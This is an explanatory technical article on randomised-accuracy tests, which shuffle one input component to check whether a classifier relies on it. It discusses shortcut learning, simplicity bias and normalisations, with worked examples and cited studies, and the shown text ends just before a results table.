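# Randomised-accuracy tests for whether a trained classifier relies on a secondary input modality

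## Why accuracy cannot show which part of the input a classifier uses

The randomised-accuracy test is a method for finding which parts of its input a trained classifier uses. A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might take a chest X-ray and return "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or take a photograph and a question and return one of four answers. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the correct classes, or labels, on a large set of examples. They then run it on a test set of labelled examples that they held back from training and normally drew at random from the same source. Its standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test items it classifies correctly.

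A component is a part of the input that a tester can replace by itself, such as an image, a sound track, a question or one half of a composite picture. Components of different kinds, such as an image and a text, are also called modalities. The primary component is the one that people expect or suspect the classifier to use most, and the secondary component is the other one, whose use is in question. A classifier with two components can score 100% while using only one of them. The randomised-accuracy test checks whether a classifier relies on a component by swapping that component at random between test items and measuring accuracy again. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defined the measure in this form, but the idea is older. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) introduced a similar measure based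 on permutation importance, which Leo Breiman described in 2001 for classifiers made of many decision trees.

A classifier relies on a component of its input if changing that component alone would change the output for at least some inputs. If the output never changes, the classifier is invariant to that component. Reliance is a property of a particular trained model, not of the data, so a component can contain everything needed to predict the label without the model using it. Fisher and colleagues make this distinction and measure reliance by how much a fixed model's expected error grows when a variable no longer carries information about the outcome. This definition is slightly narrower than one based on any change in output, because a model's outputs can change without its accuracy falling.

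### Three rules with one score

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal odds, and the input has two components, A and B, each a single number. In the training data and the test data alike, A equals y and B equals y. Here are three rules that a classifier might have learned:

- sign(A)
- sign(B)
- sign(2A + B)

The function "sign" returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The test set contains only two kinds of item. When the label is +1, both components are +1, the three quantities are 1, 1 and 3, and all three rules return +1. When the label is −1, both components are −1, the quantities are −1, −1 and −3, and all three rules return −1. So each rule scores 100%, and the three agree on every test item.

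A larger test set would not help, because even ten million items would all be copies of the same two. There are also no mistakes to inspect. The raw totals cannot show whether a rule uses B either. The third rule's total reaches 3 and the first's reaches only 1, but 2A + B always equals 3A on this data, so a rule that computed 3A would produce the same totals as the third without using B.

The rules come apart only on inputs that the ordinary data do not contain:

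| A | B | In the ordinary data? | sign(A) | sign(B) | sign(2A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes, label +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes, label −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | no | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0 | +1 | no | must guess | +1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 | no | must guess | −1 | −1 |

The third and fourth rows are conflict inputs, in which the two components point to different labels. They separate sign(B) from the other two rules. Only the last two rows, where A is blank, separate sign(A) from sign(2A + B), because when A is present its weight of 2 always outweighs B's weight of 1. The rule sign(2A + B) does rely on B, since its total moves from 3 to 1 when B flips, but its label depends on B only when A is blank.

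### The general argument

This result does not depend on the numbers in the toy example. Standard accuracy is an average over the inputs that the data source produces, so a classifier's output on any other input does not affect it. Two classifiers that return the same labels on every input that occurs must therefore have the same accuracy, and the same value of any other statistic computed from those labels. When A and B can each be only +1 or −1, there are four possible inputs. Only two of them occur in the ordinary data, so a classifier can return either label on the other two and still have a perfect score. This allows 2 × 2 = 4 perfect rules. One follows A, another follows B, a third returns +1 only if both components are +1, and the last returns +1 if either is. Telling these rules apart requires inputs in which A and B differ.

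In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call such a situation underspecified, because several features would each allow 100% accuracy on the training set, which does not determine which one to use. They picture the data as a grid with one feature along each side. The ordinary examples lie on the diagonal, where the two features agree, and testing a model on examples off the diagonal shows which feature it has learned.

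Accuracy can be evidence that a classifier uses the secondary component, B, but only when it exceeds the best score that the primary component, A, allows by itself. If A matched the label on only 90% of items, no rule that used A alone could score above 90%, so a classifier that scored 97% would have to be using B. In the three-rule example, the best score from A alone is 100%, which no classifier can exceed.

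People often do not know how high a model can score without the secondary input. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small text-only language model on ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, the model outscored all the leading image-and-text models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A top score on ReXVQA is therefore no evidence that a model has used the X-rays. On other benchmarks, models score much lower without the secondary input. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, removed the images and videos from its 522 tasks and ran GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model it had tested. The model passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts, which suggests that a high score on this test would be hard to get without the images and videos.

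### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and the ordinary test data but fails when an incidental pattern in that data no longer holds. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues did much to popularise the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task by at least three rules, using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Accuracy on test pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, the network's performance fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned location.

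Nothing in the training pictures indicates that people meant the task to be about shape rather than location. Likewise, we can't tell from the data whether sign(A) or sign(B) is the shortcut. It is sign(B) if A's link to the label will last and B's is an accident of how someone collected the examples, and sign(A) if the reverse is true.

When two components of the input each predict the label, a trained network may use only one of them. Shah and colleagues designed datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, and standard training produced networks that used the simple feature alone. They give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is easier to compute than shape and gets nearly every picture right, so a model that uses only colour fails just on the occasional polar bear. Chance also affects which rule a model learns. D'Amour,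 Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that were identical except for the random seed, the number that sets the arbitrary starting values. The models scored about equally on ordinary held-out data but performed differently on tests designed to probe particular behaviours. So even a developer who knows the data and the training recipe thoroughly may not know which rule the model learned.

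### What goes wrong in use

The harm comes when the primary component stops being informative. If A is set to zero in the running example, as if a caption were missing or a microphone had failed, the accuracy of the rule sign(A) drops from 100% to chance, although B still carries the full answer. The rule sign(2A + B) still makes no errors. Both rules had the same test accuracy, so their scores gave no reason to prefer either.

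Mucsányi and colleagues give a more everyday example of a model that takes a photograph and the question "What color are the bananas?" If the model has learned to answer from the question alone, it will probably say yellow, which is correct unless the bananas in the photograph are green.

In the best-known case from medicine, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images, at 34.2% against 1.2%. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images pooled from the two hospitals and 0.815 on images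 from a third source, in Indiana.

Differences between hospitals accounted for much of the pooled score. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital scored 0.861 on the same pooled test. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from the two training hospitals, partly by using a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

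The figures don't fully support Geirhos and colleagues' description of this as a model that predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The network scored 0.931, above the 0.861 possible from knowing the hospital alone, so it was using something else too. It still scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Some of that may come from further shortcuts, since another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without a mistake, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. These scores therefore don't show how much of the network's accuracy came from the lungs.

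In a second experiment in the same study, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score was 0.641. The Indiana data held only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of the fall there is uncertain, but the gap between the two scores is not in doubt. Using the hospital raised the network's score on the ordinary pooled test, whereas with the three rules, accuracy is the same whether the classifier uses A or B.

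### The question the test answers

In the pneumonia study, the same image contained both the patient's lungs and traces of the hospital, so the researchers could not replace one without changing the other. A classifier with separate inputs is easier to examine. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave several models multiple-choice medical questions from the journal JAMA, each with an image. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 practically tied, at 84.84% and 84.75%. Without the images, Gemini lost 9.91 percentage points and o3 lost 2.10, a difference that their ordinary scores did not reveal. Removing an image is a cruder intervention than replacing it, because a model may react to the absence itself. GPT-4o, for example, often declined to answer image-dependent questions when the image was missing.

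The randomised-accuracy test measures how much of a trained classifier's accuracy depends on the information in one named component. Randomising the secondary component shows whether the classifier loses accuracy when that component no longer carries information about the label. Randomising the primary component shows how accurate the classifier is when only the secondary component carries that information. Shah and colleagues require both results before concluding that a network relies exclusively on one component and is invariant to the other.

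## How to compute randomised accuracy and read the result

Shah and colleagues define randomised accuracy by describing how to draw the inputs for it. Draw an item and its label from the data. Then draw the chosen component again, independently, from its marginal distribution, which is the mix of values that the component takes across all items regardless of label. Put the new value in place of the old one, run the classifier, and compare its output with the item's original label. Randomised accuracy is the probability that they match. For a classifier f with components A and B, the randomised accuracy for B is

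RA(B) = Pr[ f(A, B′) = Y ]

Here A and the label Y come from one item, and B′ comes from another item, called the donor. Likewise, RA(A) = Pr[ f(A′, B) = Y ].

The replacement B′ contains no information about Y, so it can't help the classifier predict the right label. But it is still a real photograph or sound track from the data, and only its pairing with A is new.

B-randomised accuracy is named after the component that the tester replaces, so a high value means the classifier does well without information from B. This is easy to get backwards. A figure caption in the paper by Shah and colleagues swaps the two results, although the main text and tables have them right.

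### Running the test

The test needs a trained model and a set of labelled items that the model did not see in training.

1. Freeze the model. Don't retrain or adjust it at any point, and keep the prompt and all other settings the same throughout.
2. Run the model on the unaltered items. Record its standard accuracy, and save its output for each item.
3. Shuffle one component across the test set, so that each item receives the component of a random donor. Leave the labels and the other component where they are.
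4. Run the model again and score it against the original labels. The result is one estimate of the randomised accuracy for the shuffled component.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new shuffles and average the results.
6. Restore the first component, then do the same with the other one.

The definition requires an independent donor for each item, which a shuffle only approximates. A random shuffle leaves an average of one item with its own component, so with n items the measured drop is, on average, 1 − 1/n times the true drop. A true drop of 50 points would come out at 49.5 on a test set of 100. Fisher and colleagues avoid this by averaging over every possible pairing of two different items, which takes about 100 million runs of the model for 10,000 items, compared with 10,000 for a single shuffle. They also suggest splitting the test set in half and exchanging the component between the halves.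 No item can then be its own donor, and the number of runs is the same as for one shuffle.

Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, used five donors per item, repeated the calculation five times, and found that the average settled quickly. The number of repeats a tester needs depends on the size of the drop in accuracy and the size of the test set, as a later section explains.

Researchers still use this procedure, often with measures other than accuracy. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the video and the audio separately in models that answer questions about music videos. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) shuffled image features among 50,000 captioned images and measured how improbable each caption became under the model. Captions became less probable in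 at least 98.6% of cases for every model. The experiment kept the caption text, batching and numerical precision constant, and averaged over three fixed shuffles. The captions came from the training data, so the result might not hold for new examples.

### What each shuffle shows

Shuffling the secondary component, B, tests whether the model needs it. Shuffling the primary component, A, tests whether the model can classify items using B, and it is a harsh test. With two equally common classes, half of the donors belong to the other class, so A suggests the wrong label for half of the items. To classify those items correctly, the model has to rely on B despite misleading evidence from A, which is harder than relying on B when A is missing. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) found a similar effect in models that rated words for qualities such as concreteness. Showing a model an image that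 belonged to another word generally led to larger errors than showing it no image. A later section compares shuffling with other replacements, such as blanks.

The two results together support different conclusions:

| Accuracy with B (secondary) shuffled | Accuracy with A (primary) shuffled | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Falls to chance | The model's labels depend on A. B does not affect accuracy, though it may still affect the model's scores. |
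| Falls to chance | Stays the same | The model's labels depend on B, so the tester was wrong about which component is primary. |
| Falls part of the way | Falls part of the way | Both components affect the labels. |
| Falls to chance | Falls to chance | The model needs a matching pair, because the effect of one component depends on the other. |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model needs neither. It may be using a third component, or always giving the same answer. |
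| Rises | Any result | B was misleading the model on some ordinary items. |

In two rows of the table, accuracy falls to chance when A is shuffled, so that result alone doesn't show that the model ignores B. For example, suppose the correct label is +1 when A and B match and −1 when they differ. The accuracy of a model that has learned this rule falls to 50% whether the tester shuffles A or B. The tester can rule out this case only if accuracy stays steady when B is shuffled.

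RA(A) and RA(B) can total at most 150% when there are two equally common classes and the input has no third component. Both shuffles create the same kind of input, with A from one item and B from another, and differ only in which item's label counts as correct. In half of these inputs, the two items have the same label, so the model can be right under both ways of scoring. In the other half, the labels differ, so any answer is right under exactly one. The maximum total is therefore ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, or 150%. With K equally common classes, the limit is 100% plus 100%/K, which is 110% for ten classes.

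A two-class model with perfect standard accuracy must therefore lose at least 50 points over the two shuffles combined. If the two shuffled accuracies add up to well above 150%, the tester probably shuffled incorrectly, or the model is getting the answer from something that was not shuffled.

The accuracy that counts as "chance" in the table also depends on how common each class is. Suppose that 90% of items have the label +1, and a model classifies every item correctly using A alone. After A is shuffled, the model still returns +1 for 90% of items, but its answers are now independent of the labels, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A tester who expected accuracy to fall to 50% might wrongly conclude that the model was still getting useful information from B, even though 82% is lower than the 90% that a model could score by always answering +1.

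### The three rules under the test

In the earlier example, A and B both equal the label. Shuffling gives these results for its three rules:

| Rule | Standard accuracy | B shuffled | A shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(A) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| sign(B) | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| sign(2A + B) | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The test separates sign(B) from the other two rules, but it gives identical results for sign(A) and sign(2A + B). Those two rules give different labels only when A is blank, and shuffling never leaves A blank.

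The rule that returns +1 only when both components are +1 also classifies every ordinary item correctly. With B shuffled, it gets all the −1 items right, because A is still −1 for them, but only half of the +1 items. Its accuracy is therefore 75%, as it is with A shuffled. The rule that returns +1 when either component is +1 also scores 75% in both tests. Partial drops in both tests show that both components matter, but not how the model combines them.

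### Scores as well as labels

A tester has to look at raw scores to tell sign(A) from sign(2A + B). Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and return the class with the highest score. In the example, the two classifiers' raw scores are A and 2A + B. The label depends only on whether the score is above zero, so accuracy does too.

Here is one shuffle of A on a test set of four items:

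| Item | Label | Donor of A | A after the shuffle | B | Score A | Score 2A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | item 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | item 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | item 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | −1 | item 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

Both rules get items 2 and 3 right and items 1 and 4 wrong, but the scores 2A + B still contain information about the labels. The AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive item scores higher, with ties counting as half. The score 2A + B ranks three of the four pairs correctly (item 1 above item 3, and item 2 above items 3 and 4), so its AUC is 0.75. The score A ranks one pair correctly and one incorrectly, and ties the other two, so its AUC is 0.50. The same values hold on average over a large test set. B therefore affects the scores of sign(2A + B), though too weakly to change a predicted label. Shah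 and colleagues make the same point about images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. A classifier that used both halves would keep an AUC above chance after the digits were shuffled.

These AUC values are areas under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of positive items that a model flags against the share of negative items that it flags, as the flagging threshold changes. Shah and colleagues instead define randomised AUC as the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged items that are positive against the share of positive items that the model flags. That area is still 0.50 for A but about 0.8 for 2A + B. The choice of curve matters more when classes are unequal. If 10% of items are positive, random scores give an area of 0.50 under the ROC curve but only about 0.10 under the precision-recall curve. A tester should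 say which curve an AUC refers to.

AUC can also miss a classifier's reliance on B. With B shuffled, the score 2A + B is 3 or 1 for positive items and −1 or −3 for negative ones. Every positive item still ranks above every negative one, so the AUC stays at 1.00, as it does for the score A. The effect of B appears only in the scores themselves. The size of the score 2A + B falls from 3 to 1 on half of the items, an average fall of one third over the whole test set, while the score A does not change.

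This is why Shah and colleagues compare accuracy, AUC and logits. They conclude that a two-class model relies exclusively on A and is invariant to B when it shows both of these patterns:

| | Accuracy | AUC | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shuffled | 0.50 | 0.50 | Randomly shuffled across the two classes |
| B shuffled | Same as standard | Same as standard | Essentially the same as before |

Real networks can also keep nearly the same accuracy while their logits change. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) extended the test from separate components to any part of the input that a mathematical projection can isolate. They trained a small network on 2,048 numerical features of the digit-and-photograph images. They then searched for a two-dimensional part of those features that would determine the network's output, and replaced the rest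 with features from a random donor. Accuracy fell only from 99.74% to 99.45%, but the logits changed by 24.9% relative to their original size. The network was clearly not invariant to the replaced features, even though they had almost no effect on which label it chose.

Morwani and colleagues compared the logits item by item, which is stricter than comparing their overall distribution, as Shah and colleagues did. For example, a model might add a little to its score whenever the photograph is bright, even though brightness is unrelated to the label. Shuffling the photographs would change the scores of individual items but not the overall distribution of scores in each class, so only the item-by-item comparison would reveal that the model uses the photograph.

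Some commercial models return only an answer, without scores. With these models, a tester can count how many answers change after the shuffle. If five answers go from right to wrong and another five from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though the shuffle changed ten answers.

### The drop and its normalisations

The simplest summary of a result is the drop, which is standard accuracy minus randomised accuracy. If shuffling the images lowers accuracy from 80% to 65%, the drop for images is 15 percentage points. A drop can be negative, as in the last row of the table of patterns.

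Drops are hard to compare across tasks, because some tasks leave little room above a trivial answer. Gat and colleagues therefore divide the drop by a normalising number and call the result the perceptual score. They propose two versions:

- The task-normalised score is the drop divided by one minus the accuracy of always answering with the most common class in the training data.
- The model-normalised score is the drop divided by the model's own standard accuracy.

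Task normalisation helps compare models that do different tasks. It divides the drop in accuracy by the most points a model could gain over always giving the most common answer. If that answer scores 50%, a drop of 5 points gives 5/50 = 0.10. If it scores 90%, the same drop gives 5/10 = 0.50. Within one task, the divisor is the same for every model, so this normalisation never changes their order.

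Model normalisation is for comparing models of different accuracy on the same task, and it can change their ranking. Gat and colleagues tested two models on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Shuffling the images lowered LXMERT's accuracy by 32.5 points from 69.0%, and LMH's by 26.4 points from 54.3%. LXMERT has the higher task-normalised score, at 0.47 against 0.39. But LMH has a slightly higher model-normalised score, at 0.49 against 0.47, because it lost a larger share of its original accuracy.

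The model-normalised score only partly removes the effect of a model's overall accuracy, although Gat and colleagues intend it to reflect only how much the model uses a component. For example, on a task with two equally common classes, shuffling the images might reduce one model's accuracy from 90% to 50% and another's from 70% to 50%. Both models have lost their entire advantage over guessing, but their model-normalised scores are 40/90 = 0.44 and 20/70 = 0.29, so the more accurate model still appears to use images more. Dividing each drop by the model's original advantage over guessing (40 and 20 percentage points) would give both a score of 1.

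The two scores also have different maximum values. When a perfect model depends entirely on one component and has K equally common classes, its model-normalised score is 1 − 1/K, or 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. A model-normalised score of 0.5 can therefore mean total reliance on the component in a two-class task but partial reliance in a ten-class task. The task-normalised score for the same model is 1 for any K, but it can exceed 1 when the classes are unequal. In the example with 90% positive items, the drop is 18 points and the available gain is 10, so the score is 1.8. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that scores above 1 are possible but consider them unlikely in practice.

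Fisher and colleagues prefer a ratio, the model's error after the shuffle divided by its error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the error doubled. The same drop in accuracy gives a much larger ratio when the model is very accurate. A 5-point drop gives a ratio of 51 if error rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, but only 1.25 if it rises from 20% to 25%. If the model makes no errors before the shuffle, the ratio is undefined. Because each summary leaves something out, testers should report the standard accuracy and both randomised accuracies along with any score, so that readers can calculate the others.

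### Permutation importance

This test descends from permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in *Random Forests*. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each grown from a random sample of the training data. For each tree, Breiman took the examples that its sample had left out, shuffled one variable among them, and ran them through the tree. The variable's importance was the percentage rise in the forest's error. One forest identified the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a forest that used only that issue did about as well as one that used all 16. Fisher and colleagues adapted the measure to any kind of model by shuffling the inputs to the whole model instead of to each tree. If the loss in their definition is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, their expected loss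 after shuffling equals one minus the randomised accuracy of Shah and colleagues.

An older way to measure a variable's importance is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. As Fisher and colleagues point out, this involves two different models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on the variable. Retraining and shuffling can give sharply different results. Breiman considered a forest with two identical, informative variables. Its trees use each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the error. But both variables carry the same information, so removing either one and regrowing the forest would not raise the error.

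## What the test showed on images built from two datasets

Shah and colleagues introduced randomised accuracy in a study of simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training methods to produce networks that compute simple functions of their inputs. Other researchers had used this tendency to explain why large networks work well on new data, but Shah and colleagues looked for its drawbacks. They needed to know how simple each part of an input was and how well it predicted the label, so they made their own data.

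### A digit above a vehicle

One of the datasets, MNIST-CIFAR, combines small images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). Each combined image has a digit in its top half and a photograph in its bottom half. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000. Because the two collections are unrelated, the halves have nothing in common except the label.

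Either half is enough to classify nearly every image. Telling a 0 from a 1 is easy, and GoogLeNet, a standard image-classification network, reached 95.4% when Shah and colleagues trained it to tell the cars from the trucks without any digits. They then trained GoogLeNet and three other standard networks on the complete images, and shuffled each half in turn:

| Network | Standard accuracy | AUC, photographs shuffled | AUC, digits shuffled |
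|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The AUC here is the area under the precision-recall curve, and 0.50 is the level of guessing.

Shuffling the photographs put the wrong vehicle under about half of the digits, but all four networks still ranked every image of one class above every image of the other. Shuffling the digits left the networks close to guessing, even though every image still contained a photograph that matched its label. The values of 0.52 are consistent with at most a faint influence from the photograph.

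GoogLeNet gives the clearest comparison because it was trained on photographs alone and also on both halves together. It reached 95.4% with photographs alone, so it was able to learn from them. After training on both halves, its standard accuracy was 100%, but its accuracy was close to chance when only the photographs were informative. The standard accuracy did not reveal this failure to use the photographs.

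Shah and colleagues found support for the same conclusion in a different kind of experiment. They searched for a single small change to the pixels that would make DenseNet121 fail on most images when added to all of them. The search could alter either half, but 99.3% of the resulting change fell on the digits. They also built versions of the dataset with other classes, using the digits 1 and 4 in one and photographs of planes and ships in another, and report that the findings held for both.

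These results don't show why the networks relied more on the digits than on the photographs. A digit is simpler than a photograph, but it also has more contrast, a plain background and less variation between examples. Any of these differences might have made the digits easier to learn.

### Features with a measurable simplicity

To isolate simplicity, the researchers used synthetic data in which each item is a list of numbers, each a separate feature. In a linear feature, positive items have values from 0.1 to 1 and negative items from −1 to −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. In a slab feature, the two classes alternate along the number line. With three slabs, the negative items lie in the middle and the positive items on both sides, so two cuts are needed. Five slabs need four cuts, and seven need six. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number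 of straight pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature, which here equals the number of cuts.

Every feature ranges from −1 to 1 and perfectly predicts the label on its own. The researchers also rotated the data at random before training, so that no single input to the network corresponded to a single feature. This removes the most obvious advantages a digit has over a photograph.

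The first of these datasets had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on it. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, while shuffling all 49 slab features together left it at 1.00. A second dataset had one five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features, with no linear feature, and the networks relied entirely on the five-slab one. So the networks prefer features that are simple relative to the others in the dataset, and can rely entirely on a kind of feature in one dataset that they leave unused in another.

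Shah and colleagues then raised the number of complex features to 249 and used a network with 2,000 hidden units, which had ample capacity to use all of them. The AUC was again 0.50 with the simple feature shuffled and 1.00 with the complex ones shuffled.

The test takes all 249 replacement values for an item from the same donor. In about half of the items, the donor belongs to the other class, so 249 features indicate one label and a single feature indicates the other. The second figure shows that the network predicted the single feature's label every time.

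As with GoogLeNet, the researchers checked that the networks were able to learn the slab features. When they removed the simple feature and retrained on the same number of examples, the networks used the slab features and reached 100%.

### Why training settles on the simple feature

Shah and colleagues proved that this must happen for a small network. Their theorem concerns items made of d numbers. The first number equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a three-slab feature, which is 0 for negative items and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones. The rest are noise. The network has one layer of hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Training changes only the weights in these sums, which start as small random numbers.

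According to the theorem, after a fixed number of training steps the network almost certainly makes very few errors, and every hidden unit weights the first number far more heavily than the slab feature. The ratio between the two weights grows roughly as the square root of d, the count of numbers in each item. Ignoring constants and slowly growing terms, the ratio is about 100 for items with 10,000 numbers. The weights on the slab feature barely move from their random starting values.

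This happens because each training step changes a weight in proportion to the average of the label times the input, taken over the items for which the unit is active. The first number equals the label, so this product is always +1 and every active item moves the weight in the same direction. For the slab feature, the product is 0 for negative items and equally often +1 and −1 for positive ones, so the changes nearly cancel. A small imbalance remains because a unit that starts with a slightly positive weight on the slab feature is active slightly more often when that feature is +1. This imbalance takes time to build up, and by then the first number alone classifies almost every item correctly, so little error is left to drive further learning.

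Slab features therefore lose because their average value carries no information about the label at the start, not because they are less informative overall. The proof applies only to this network and dataset, and it requires the number of training examples to grow at least in proportion to d². The evidence for deeper networks and images is experimental.

### A good score that should have been better

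In the experiments so far, relying on the simple feature did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues also made a dataset in which it did. The dataset had one linear feature and 49 seven-slab features, and for 10% of items they gave the linear feature a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the label. A rule that uses only the linear feature must guess on those items and gets half of them wrong, so its accuracy is at most 95%, while a rule that uses any one of the slab features can still reach 100%.

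The researchers trained six fully connected networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units. For each, they searched a grid of training settings and kept the version with the highest accuracy on separate validation data. These are the ranges across the six networks:

| Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training items | 98.4–99.9% |
| Test items, unaltered | 94.0–94.9% |
| Test items, all slab features shuffled | 94.1–94.6% |
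| Test items, linear feature shuffled | 49.7–49.8% |

In the last two rows, shuffling all 49 of the better features changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 percentage points, while shuffling the one inferior feature, the linear one, lowered it by about 45 points. The networks had only reached the best score available from that linear feature. Networks of the same sizes reached 100% after the researchers removed it from the data, so including an informative input had made the classifier worse. A developer who saw only the second row would probably miss this and be satisfied, especially after a search through many settings had failed to improve the score.

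The training scores in the first row exceed the 95% that the linear feature allows by itself, but a large network can exceed that limit by partly memorising its training items. Only a score above 95% on items the network has not seen is evidence that it learned to use the slab features.

Shah and colleagues tried two common remedies on their datasets: combining the predictions of several separately trained networks, and adversarial training, which feeds a network inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Each brought some improvement, but the resulting classifiers still made no use of the complex features. The researchers also searched through training settings without success, but noted that this does not rule out some version of standard training succeeding.

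### Changing the shape of each unit's response

Five years later, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that changing a network's design could change which features it relies on. They altered the activation function, the curve that each hidden unit applies to its weighted total. The usual choice, which the network in the theorem also uses, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Teney and colleagues replaced it with a curve through about 50 points and used a search to set the height of each point.

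The search used two nested loops. The inner loop trained a new network with the current curve, and the outer loop adjusted the curve to raise that network's accuracy on separate validation images. All the images were collages of a digit and a photograph, with ten classes instead of two. In the training images, both halves predicted the label. When the validation images had informative photographs and digits from random classes, the search produced a curve suited to learning from photographs. When the digits were informative and the photographs came from random classes, it produced a curve suited to learning from digits.

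The test images followed the same plan, so the results are effectively randomised accuracies. When only the photographs were informative, the network with ReLU units scored no better than chance (10%). The curve suited to photographs moved the network towards using them, and the curve suited to digits moved it away from them. The training images were the same throughout.

Teney and colleagues take this as evidence that simplicity bias is not an inevitable result of the training method. But even with the better curve, accuracy on photographs stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits, so the gain depended on stopping early. The network was also very small, with a single layer of 32 units.

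The search is also hard to use in practice because it needs validation images in which the digits no longer match the label. A developer must therefore already suspect the digits and be able to randomise them. Removing simplicity bias everywhere would not make sense either. When Teney and colleagues ran the search on ordinary image-classification tasks, starting from ReLU, it returned a curve much like ReLU but smoother, with little gain in accuracy.

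### Changing the optimiser

The choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, can also matter. The standard experiments of 2020 used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, a measure of how strongly the error depends on that weight. Adam, an alternative, divides each step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with consistently small gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients. This ought to help the network learn slab features, whose weights have only small gradients at first.

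In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a variant of the slab data in which the values form bell-shaped clusters instead of sharp bands. They proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent learns a rule that uses only the simple feature, while a simplified form of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient learns a rule that uses both features. When they compared gradient descent with full Adam in an experiment, the two learned rules had visibly different shapes, but their accuracy on ordinary test items differed by only 0.32 percentage points.

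Vasudeva and colleagues also compared the optimisers on a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the photograph always matched the label and the digit matched it in 95% of training images, so a rule based on the digit alone would score 95% on such data. They tested on a balanced set in which the digit agreed with the photograph only half of the time. A test set with shuffled digits has the same make-up, but they summarised the results differently, by reporting the lowest accuracy among four groups of images, one for each combination of digit and vehicle.

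This measure has a different zero point from randomised accuracy. A classifier that uses only the digit gets everything right in the two groups where the digit matches the label and everything wrong in the other two. Its randomised accuracy is 50%, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. These are the averages over five training runs:

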